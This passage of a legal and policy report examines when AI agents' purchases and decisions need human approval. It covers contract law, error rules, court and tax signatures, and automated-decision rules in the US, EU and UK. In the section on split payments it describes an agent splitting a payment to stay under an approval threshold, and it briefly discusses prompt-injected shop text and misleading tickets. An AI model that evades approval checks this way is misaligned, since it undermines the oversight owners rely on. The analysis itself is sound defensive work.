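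A staged checkpoint relies on the system staying the same. If the developer replaces the model after the first 500 patients, the agreement figures no longer describe the system in use. IMDA recommends that organisations define which changes to an agent will trigger a new review. For a system like Nolla's, the pilot could return to the first stage for a while after a model change.

### Split payments and small errors

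Any threshold gives people and software a reason to stay just below it. If an agent needs approval for payments over $500, it could pay a $900 invoice in two instalments. It may do this without trying to deceive anyone, just to finish the task, after finding that larger payments stall and smaller ones go through. A supplier or an impatient employee could also split the invoice deliberately to avoid the need for approval.

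US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers began splitting their deposits to avoid the report. Banks must now add up a customer's cash deposits from the same day, and splitting them to avoid the report is a crime. A deployer can likewise apply its approval threshold to the total paid to one supplier in a week, or for one project.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company cited in IMDA's framework, caps the total of each payroll run. Each month, before its agent calculates salaries, the human resources director signs a credential that states which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and the maximum combined bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Because the cap covers the total, the agent can't get around it by splitting the transfer. The cap can't detect an overpayment to one employee that is offset by an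 underpayment to another, so the company still needs to check individual salaries.

A misleading description can also put an action in the wrong tier. In Dayos's system the agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is, so a cleverly worded ticket might make a security change look like routine maintenance. Ordinary software can choose the tier more safely, using facts that the requester can't rewrite, such as which account the change affects and what that account can do. IMDA prefers fixed controls of this kind to written instructions, which it warns an agent may bypass or "forget".

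Small errors are harder to deal with because each one falls below any sensible threshold for approval. Suppose a restaurant's agent places 1,000 orders a month at $15 each and gets 2% of them wrong. Those errors cost up to $300 a month. Approving every order would take $1,000 of the manager's time and, if she caught half the errors, save at most $150. She is right not to approve each order, but the restaurant still loses money to the errors.

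Sampling works better here. If she checks 100 of the orders afterward, she spends $100 and has about a 63% chance of finding at least one error. Finding one can be worth far more than $15, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. If all 20 bad orders have the same cause, such as an outdated product code, she can fix the code and stop the whole loss. If they are unrelated, she gains very little from the sample and may have to accept the $300 as a cost of using the agent.

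Some small errors also grow as other steps rely on them. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other steps to order far too much or too little stock. The loss from the first mistake then includes all the losses that follow from it, so checking the inventory figure may be worth more than checking any one of the orders.

An audit doesn't help when each small action is irreversible, as when an agent trying to book a table gives the user's address to one restaurant after another. Requiring the agent to ask the user once it has shared the address with a set number of businesses would limit the damage without interrupting her for the first one or two.

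## Whether a contract made by an agent needs a human act

If a restaurant checks only 100 of its agent's 1,000 monthly orders, the other 900 are almost certainly still binding in the United States. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer.

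A human act matters less to whether a contract exists than to two harder questions: what a user can do when her agent gets an order wrong, and which of the seller's terms she has accepted.

### Where the law finds the intention

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual. Like the *Restatement*'s commentary, the drafters' official comments treat such a program as its user's tool. Their main example is a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and thought courts might read the definition to cover them. Proskauer thinks today's AI agents arguably fit the definition.

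A contract needs intention, which a program doesn't have. The comments find it in "the programing and use of the machine". In 1999, the company that programmed an ordering system was often the company that used it. With an AI agent these are usually different parties, and Proskauer notes that a developer could program an agent to favour a particular seller. The user's intention then has to come from the instruction she gave, the limits she set and her decision to switch the agent on. So there is still a human act behind the contract, but it may have happened weeks earlier and been much vaguer than the deal it led to.

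Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comments, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. The comments give an example of three purchase orders that bear a buyer's name and are all equally attributable to her. She types her name on the first, an employee with authority types it on the second, and her computer, programmed to respond to stock levels, issues the third.

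The comments also treat the stock computer's order as signed, which is surprising because UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". Clicking "I agree" at the end of an online order qualifies, but using a cryptographic key only to get access to something does not. By the same reasoning, a face scan that confirms an order on the screen is probably a signature, while one that only unlocks a phone is not. But if the computer's order is signed, the intent to sign can also come from setting up the system. This matters because US states generally won't enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a signed record, with exceptions such as for goods the buyer has already accepted, and an agent can apparently meet that requirement with nobody watching.

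Section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent refers only to review "at the time of the action", so a program still qualifies if its user set limits beforehand.

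Under E-SIGN, a contract can't be denied effect solely because a program made it, but other law must determine whether the program's act is attributable to the user. If a thief breaks into a user's account and uses her agent to buy things, she can say that the purchases were not her act. Prompt injection is harder, because her own agent places the order from her own account, and neither statute addresses it. E-SIGN is especially important in New York, whose own electronic-signature law doesn't mention electronic agents.

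English courts accepted contracts made by machine without a statute. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine at the entrance to a car park. The Court of Appeal treated the contract as complete at the machine, even though nobody from the company was present, so the company could not rely on conditions the driver could read only once inside.

### Does the error rule let users undo an agent's mistake?

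Some writers on AI agents believe that section 10(2) of UETA lets a customer reverse a transaction if the agent gave her no means of preventing or correcting an error. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a shopping bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* makes the same claim and adds that the rule applies "even if the user made the error". If they are right, approval screens are close to compulsory, because a user could reverse a mistaken purchase made without one, and no contract term could take that right away.

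Section 10(2) is much narrower than this. An individual can avoid the effect of an electronic record only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The transaction is automated on at least one side and involves an individual, meaning a human being.
2. That individual made the error.
3. She made it in dealing with the electronic agent of another person.
4. That electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
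5. On learning of it, she promptly told the other person about the error and that she had not meant to be bound.
6. She took reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other person asked.
7. She has not used it or gained any benefit from it.

The rule suits a shopper who types 1,000 when she means 100 and has no clerk to ask whether she is sure. It also gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen, because the rule does not apply to sellers that have one.

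A misreading by the user's own agent fails the second condition, because the agent made the error. The best argument for the popular view, though probably wrong, relies on section 9. If the agent's acts count as the user's, then its misreading is her error, and she made it in dealing with the seller's website, which is another person's electronic agent. But section 9 applies to any "person", including a company, whereas section 10(2) refers to an "individual". The comments also limit section 10(2) to "human error" and leave errors by an electronic agent to other rules. The comments do not bind a court, but judges often rely on them.

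A user could also argue that the AI company runs the agent, so the agent belongs to "another person". This argument might help someone who typed the wrong date into the agent's chat window. It would not help someone whose agent misread the right date, and it would make an airline lose a sale because another company's app was missing a screen.

Some states have changed the wording, though Massachusetts kept it under the heading *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* requires only "an error made in dealing with" another person's electronic agent, without specifying who must have made it. A Nevada user could therefore argue that her agent's misreading counts, though the legislature may only have meant to simplify the sentence. The version on the Maine Legislature's website refers to the electronic agent "of a person" instead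 of "another person", which might cover a user's typing error in dealing with her own agent. Maryland has a separate defence, headed *Electronic error*, for a consumer who creates a mistaken message "using an information processing system", whoever owns the system. But it belongs to a statute on software and digital information, so it wouldn't apply to a flight booking.

Suppose the family in Wagman's holiday example wants to leave on 19 June and ends up with a non-refundable flight on 12 June. Under the standard wording, the result depends on who made the error and who saw the date:

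| How the wrong date got through | Can the family use section 10(2)? |
|---|---|
| A parent types 12 June on the airline's site, which has no confirmation screen | Yes, if she tells the airline promptly and nobody has flown |
| A parent types 12 June, and the airline's site shows the date and asks her to confirm | No |
| The agent misreads the instruction and books with no screen at all | Probably not, because the agent made the error |
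| The agent misreads the instruction and clicks through the airline's confirmation screen | Probably not, for the same reason, and the airline did offer a chance to correct it |
| The agent misreads the instruction, its approval screen shows 12 June, and a parent taps Approve | Probably not, though the error is now partly hers |

In the last case, the parent made a mistake by tapping Approve, which satisfies the rule's requirement of a mistake by an individual. But the same screen gave her a chance to catch it. She could argue that the rule refers to an opportunity provided by the airline's system, and hers came from her agent's provider. A court might accept that reading, but doing so would reward her for ignoring a correct date.

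The Future of Privacy Forum presents this rule as a reason for AI companies to add confirmation prompts. On the narrower reading, the rule mainly gives merchants a reason to add them. Stern and Greenwood also mention a better reason for AI companies, which doesn't depend on section 10. A user who had the chance to correct a purchase and let it go ahead has arguably ratified it, meaning that she adopted it as her own.

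Section 10(1) gets less attention but may be more useful to people who authorise an agent in advance. It applies when the parties have agreed to use a security procedure for detecting changes or errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and the other would have found the error by following it too, the first party can avoid the record. The rule covers both machine and human errors, and companies can also use it.

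A signed mandate might qualify as such a procedure. Suppose the family's mandate lists acceptable flights, all on 19 June, and the airline's software skips the required check and sells the agent a seat on 12 June. The family could have a statutory right to cancel because it followed the procedure and the airline did not. It would have to show that both parties had agreed to use the procedure, which may be difficult if each has a contract only with the companies between them. The right would not help the family if the mandate left out the date.

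The ordinary law of mistake governs everything else. Stern and Greenwood set out the American test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The family would probably lose, because thousands of people fly on 12 June and nothing about the booking looks wrong. A court might also hold that people who send an agent shopping accept the risk of errors like this. The mistaken party has a better chance when the order is absurd, as in one of Proskauer's examples, where a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The seller's software might not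 query that order, though a shopkeeper might well do so.

### Whose knowledge counts when both sides are programs

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices, and most of the offers on it disappeared. Quoine's software then began buying ether for some customers who had traded with borrowed money, at whatever price was available. B2C2's program had a fallback price for an empty market, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. Trades went through at around that price. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

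Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine had to show that the programmer knew anyone accepting his fallback price would be mistaken, and that he meant to exploit this. He had chosen the price as a precaution and had not foreseen these events, so Quoine breached its contract by reversing the trades. Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

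B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input and its programmer could in principle predict every price. Programmers don't determine an AI agent's offers in this way. If a court asked what the seller's programmers knew, a buyer would almost never be able to prove that they knew of her agent's mistake, because they wrote the software before she placed her order. Lord Mance's approach suits AI agents better, at least for orders that any person would recognise as a mistake. It wouldn't help the family, because a reasonable airline employee would see nothing strange in the booking.

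In a variation on the wrong-date problem, Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, and leaves a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas. A receptionist who read the note would recognize the mistake. Under UETA, the hotel receives a message once it reaches the right system, even if no individual is aware of it. But receiving a message is different from knowing what it means, and the Act leaves the effect of the note to other law.

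The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The drafters considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind. They discussed looking at the design of the party's system and the circumstances in which the party started using it, which is close to the Singapore majority's approach, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

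### When an agent does something unexpected

A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one reflects international opinion. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it or intervened in making it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

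Article 8, which countries can leave out, softens this. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers surprising results from a system that works as designed, as well as interference by outsiders. If a shop planted text on its website that made an agent buy 20 phones, it could not hold the user to the order. An innocent shop could, unless it should have realised something was wrong.

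In the United States, UETA's section 10(2) protects someone who mistypes but offers little to someone whose agent malfunctions. Article 8 covers malfunctions and leaves typing errors to an earlier UN convention. Section 10(2) also overrides any contrary contract term, whereas the parties can agree to exclude article 8, and a seller's standard terms probably would exclude it. Neither rule helps when an agent makes a plausible mistake, such as booking a flight for the wrong weekend, because the airline has no reason to suspect an error.

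The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, has tried to give consumers more protection. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules that the institute's members adopted in April 2025. In *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained two of these rules. Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to build in either a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of the assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect.

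The model rules do not require a human act before every contract, because an objection model presumably lets the purchase proceed unless the consumer objects. They also put the duty on the supplier that designs the assistant, which seems sensible because a trader dealing with the assistant can't see whether the consumer had a chance to confirm or object.

Article 22 is more contentious. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, said at the webinar that it might be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the rules might go too far and discourage innovation. Tang's concern is serious because a shop that fills an ordinary order in good faith cannot guard against a defect in the buyer's software. It would be fairer for the assistant's supplier to bear the loss, since it can fix the defect. The rules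 are only proposals, though Twigg-Flesner, one of their drafters, recommends them as a template for the UK in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*.

### Laws that require a person to have had a chance to look

Several African statutes come closer to requiring a human act. Under Zambia's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2009), a party dealing with an electronic agent was not bound by the terms unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed them before the agreement. Zambia replaced the Act in 2021, but Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) has the same rule, and both Acts resemble a 2002 South African statute.

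These laws require an opportunity to read the terms, but nobody has to read them or approve anything. Ugandan law binds someone who uses an electronic agent whether or not she reviewed its actions, subject to the protection for anyone who deals with another party's agent.

When the family's agent bargains with the airline's agent, the family is on both sides of that distinction because it uses one electronic agent and deals with another. It would be bound by terms the airline had posted on its website for anyone to read. But if the airline's agent offered a fare without checked bags and the family's agent accepted within a second, the family could argue that no person could have reviewed the offer in time. On this reading, a company that wants its automated bargains to be binding would have to slow them down or publish the possible terms beforehand.

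In the European Union, article 8(2) of the *Consumer Rights Directive* requires online traders to ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay when they place an order. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, it must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the trader does not comply, the order does not bind the consumer. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. The rule applies to flights, even though most of the Directive, including the 14-day right to cancel, does not.

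The EU's Court of Justice applies the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a customer reserved hotel rooms on Booking.com by pressing a button whose German label meant "complete booking". The Court held that only the words on the button count, so an explanation elsewhere on the page could not make up for an unclear label.

The Directive's drafters did not anticipate that software would press the button. A trader would argue that it labelled the button correctly and that the agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement. The consumer would reply that the rule exists to make a person notice that she is about to spend money, which did not happen here. If she is right, European consumers would not be bound by any purchase that an agent completed alone. That would be a strange result for someone who had asked the agent to buy, so a court might accept her earlier instruction as the acknowledgement,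 provided it clearly authorised payment. A purchase through a direct data connection is riskier for the trader, because it may have no button.

Adding a checkpoint only partly solves this. ChatGPT Wallet, which is not yet available in Europe, has a button marked "Approve". If a European court treated tapping it as placing the order, the court could find the label too vague, even with the total shown just above. "Buy and pay €60" would be safer. The European Law Institute's earlier work recommended clarifying several directives for purchases made by software, according to its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. The Digital Fairness Act is a new opportunity to do so, and the Commission was expected to propose it in the last quarter of 2026, according to CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026).

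### What a click proves, and what an agent's click proves

American courts often decide whether a click amounted to agreement, but they have no general rule about how buttons must be labeled. Most of these cases concern arbitration clauses, which prevent a customer from suing in court. A company usually has to show that it gave reasonable notice of its terms and that the customer did something that clearly showed agreement.

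In *Kauders v. Uber* (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce Uber's terms because a customer could register without noticing them. The National Consumer Law Center's guide *Challenging Electronic Assent* quotes the court's view that clicking a button lacks the "solemnity" of signing a document. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a website's terms did not bind a customer. The website stated that customers agreed to the terms by "signing up", but the buttons below that wording read "Continue" and "Redeem now", so a customer could not be sure which click meant agreement.

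Companies win when the wording is clear. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) describes a court that enforced terms because the user had to click a button stating that she agreed to them. Courts have generally rejected the excuse that the terms were hard to read on a phone. A click is therefore good evidence of agreement when the terms are easy to see, the wording says that clicking means accepting them, and the company can prove which version it displayed.

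These tests are based on what a human reader would notice. An agent can process pale grey print at the bottom of a page as easily as a headline, so a seller could argue that the agent had notice of every term. The seller would then need to show that notice to the agent was notice to the user. Agency law has a rule like that for human agents, who have a duty to pass on what they learn, but an AI agent has no such duty, and courts would have to extend the rule to software.

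Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, thinks that users will have a stronger argument that terms are unconscionable when an agent accepts them. Companies usually answer that the customer could have read the terms and chose to continue, but a customer whose agent went through the checkout never saw the page. Patel still doubts that courts will strike down standard terms altogether, and they have good reason not to. A customer who would have been bound by her own careless click should not escape because software did the clicking. Her case is much better against a term that changes what she bought, as in Patel's example of an agent that orders a replacement household product under terms that turn the purchase into a subscription.

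It may also be unclear which terms apply, because the merchant, the marketplace, the agent's provider and the payment company may each have their own, and these terms can change between the user's instruction and the purchase. Patel advises companies to choose one event as the act of agreement, design the system around it, and keep a dated copy of the terms in force at that moment. He also recommends asking the user to confirm high-risk decisions again, because the more an agent chooses for itself, the harder it is to say that the user agreed to the result.

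Approval at a checkpoint is good evidence that the user agreed to what the screen showed. The user in OpenAI's launch video could hardly deny agreeing to buy the herbs at the price on his screen. If the seller's website had an arbitration clause that wasn't on the approval screen, his tap would be weak evidence that he accepted it. A court could find that he bought the herbs but never gave up his right to sue. A merchant that wants its standard terms to bind an agent's user therefore needs to put them on the approval screen, or at least put a clear link to them beside the button.

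### When a person has to act

No person has to act when an agent makes an ordinary purchase in the United States. Someone must have put the agent to use, but they can do that long before the purchase and with very general instructions. The restaurant's 900 unchecked orders are therefore binding, and a manager's approval of each one would not make them more valid.

A contract made by an agent needs a human act if one of the parties insists on it. According to the UN guide, a contract can require human involvement, and a seller can refuse to accept an order until a person confirms it. A buyer can set the same requirement, like the café owner whose supplier knows that her agent cannot sign. The buyer has to tell the seller, because a private instruction to her agent might not prevent a contract. In the EU and the UK, a consumer may also have to acknowledge personally that she must pay for an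 order, at least until a court decides whether an agent can do this for her.

In other cases an approval is useful as evidence. It weakens any claim by the user that a hacker placed the order or that her agent misunderstood her, and it can show that she accepted a surprising term. This evidence mostly helps the seller and the agent's provider. The user benefits mainly if she reads the approval screen and refuses a bad deal.

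## Acts and decisions for which the law requires a person

Laws in the United States and Europe reserve certain acts for people or restrict what a company may do without a person involved. A restaurant's AI agent can order flour on its own, for example, but a person has to sign the restaurant's tax return. The laws also cover court filings, refusals of medical treatment, decisions about loans and jobs, and, in Europe, many online payments. A person can satisfy some of these rules by tapping a screen, but others require the person to look into the matter first.

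### Signing a court filing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer must sign, in her own name, every paper filed in a US federal trial court, or the party must sign personally if he has no lawyer. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly signs it. *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) sets out the rule's text.

Signing a court filing takes almost no effort. Under Rule 5, a filing counts as signed if it goes through the lawyer's electronic account with her authority and has her name in the signature block. An agent with access to that account could file a motion after she approves it with one tap, or perhaps under permission she gave the week before.

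By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as she knows, the law and the evidence support what it says. Richmond's extract shows that the certification applies whether she signs, files or submits the paper, or relies on it later, so she can't avoid the duty by leaving the filing to software.

Under an older version of the rule, signing a paper certified that the signer had read it. The drafters removed that wording in 1993 as unnecessary, because nobody can make the required inquiry without reading the paper. The US Supreme Court had applied the older version in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991). A publisher of trade directories had accused a rival of copying ten entries that contained deliberate mistakes. The judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses listed and found that nine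 of the ten entries contained no mistake. The Court held that a client who signs a filing must also make a reasonable inquiry, and that good faith does not excuse failing to make one.

Lawyers who file cases invented by a language model fail the same test, since they could have looked the cases up. In *Heimkes*, a lawyer filed several papers with fabricated citations without verifying them. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court found bad faith and imposed sanctions under Rule 11 and its inherent powers. It also ordered its opinion filed in every case in which the lawyer appeared over the next twelve months. In February 2026 a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, fined them $7,500 and referred them for discipline. He called their breaches of Rule 11(b) the worst he had seen (Mealey's, *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’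 Rule Violations Ever Seen*, 2026).

These penalties have not stopped the practice. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" and cited a database that listed 239 cases involving US lawyers as of 18 February. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its work. But the cases show that requiring a signature doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the document, even when the signer's career is at risk.

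A lawyer's signature gives the court someone to hold responsible. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a lawyer's duties of competence, supervision and candour as "nondelegable". A lawyer can delegate the drafting to an agent but remains answerable for the result.

### Signing a tax return

US tax law requires a taxpayer to sign a return under penalty of perjury. On the standard individual form, she declares that she has examined the return and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. If she signs without reading the return, her declaration that she examined it is false, even if every figure is right.

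A taxpayer who files online usually signs with a five-digit PIN and proves her identity with a figure from last year's return. If a professional prepares the return, the taxpayer can sign a form authorising the preparer to enter the PIN. She must see the completed return before signing the form, so the procedure already works much like an approval checkpoint for an AI agent.

A taxpayer who wilfully signs a tax return she believes to be false can be guilty of a felony and face up to three years in prison. If she skims the return and misses an AI agent's mistake, she has probably not committed that crime, but she may still owe a civil penalty, generally 20% of the tax she underpaid through negligence. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed his tax software. A taxpayer whose agent found the documents and chose the deductions would have a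 somewhat better excuse, because she would not have typed in the mistake herself, but she would still have signed a statement that she had examined the return.

### Refusing medical treatment

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers health plans and disability insurers that use software to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay or modify" care on that ground (as quoted in Proskauer, 2024). Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues may do so.

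Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), a health plan's ordinary staff may approve a doctor's request, and the ban on software denying, delaying or modifying care does not stop it from approving one. An insurer could therefore let an agent approve the easy cases and send every doubtful one to a clinician. Sending a case to a clinician may delay it, but the referral is probably lawful if it meets California's deadlines for these decisions, generally five business days or 72 hours in urgent cases.

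A clinician who merely confirms the software's refusals would not satisfy the law. She must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and that company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, according to ProPublica, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The timing may not matter under SB 1120, which also covers reviews after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

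California's law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to infer from logs that a doctor had not really done one. A health plan that breaks the law risks civil and criminal penalties, according to Reed Smith (2024). Utah has taken a different approach to medical judgements with its pilots of AI prescribing.

### When a credit score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies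 on the contract or on consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee press the last button. The Court limited one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

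If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally didn't know how SCHUFA calculated scores. The Court therefore held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank would refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

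Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depended on that finding of fact. This makes the test awkward to apply, since a bank might follow 98% of low scores whether its staff never look at anything else or look carefully and find that the scores are good. The Court asked how far the score determined the outcome, which is a different question from how carefully anyone reviewed the score.

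The case also involved two companies. If a letting company runs its own agent and an employee approves each refusal, the more direct question is whether the employee is genuinely involved in the decision. European regulators' guidance, as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised it in 2019, requires reviewers to weigh up the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and to have the authority and competence to reject it.

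The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a demanding version of this test in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement looked little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained their qualifications or knowledge. Naming a reviewer in a log will not be enough if the company can't show what the reviewer was able to judge.

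### Britain's choice between a reviewer and safeguards

The UK inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

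A British company that uses software to reject job applicants can therefore either involve a person properly before each decision or automate the decision and provide the safeguards. It breaks the law if it does neither, typically because it mistakenly believes that a manager's click counts as proper human involvement.

The Act calls a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't define "meaningful", beyond requiring people to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Under draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. They must act before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did.

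The ICO's draft also rejects two arrangements that work well elsewhere. The first is checking only a sample of decisions, which is sensible for a restaurant agent's orders but leaves an employer with no human involvement in the rejections it doesn't check. The second is counting the design of a system as involvement in its later decisions, although US contract law can find a user's intention in how she set up a program.

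The same manager can be meaningfully involved in one hiring decision and not in another, as an example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows. The manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but another candidate may be rejected on a low automated score, "even though by the click of a human hiring manager".

Companies seem to commonly mistake a token human review for real human involvement in a decision. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few for a national estimate.

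The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A screen with accept and reject buttons would meet that test even if the officer never read it. Parliament evidently knew how to write a rule that such a checkpoint would satisfy, but it wrote a stricter one for ordinary organisations.

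### California's three conditions

In September 2025, California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use automated technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

They apply only where technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because no person is sufficiently involved. To count as involved, a person must:

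- know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the business avoids the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise it must give people notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Under one exception, the business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

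An earlier draft of the California rules would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a person's decision. That might have included a credit score that a lender followed in nearly every case, like the one in the SCHUFA case. The final rules don't cover a lender that relies heavily on the score, provided its staff actually analyse each file. Because the California test depends on the reviewer's work and the SCHUFA test on the score's influence, a company that operates in both California and the EU could fall outside the California rules but still be covered by the EU's.

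### The power to intervene under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight mostly concerns what people must be able to do rather than what they must do in each case. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 law article, argues that this last duty is hard to enforce and takes too little account of the conditions in which people work.

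An agent that shortlists job applicants could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act without stopping for approval, provided that someone competent could step in. Remote biometric identification is the exception. A stadium that uses cameras to match faces with a list of banned fans, for example, could not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm, if they consider a second check disproportionate.

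Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules will not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that buys recruitment software in 2027 could therefore use it for years before Article 14 applies to it, though the GDPR already applies to that employer.

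### Approving a payment

European payment law comes closest to requiring the kind of checkpoint that ChatGPT Wallet has. Under a 2015 directive, banks must generally apply strong customer authentication when someone makes an electronic payment. The payer has to prove her identity with at least two of the following: something only she knows (such as a PIN), something only she has (such as her phone) and a physical trait (such as her face).

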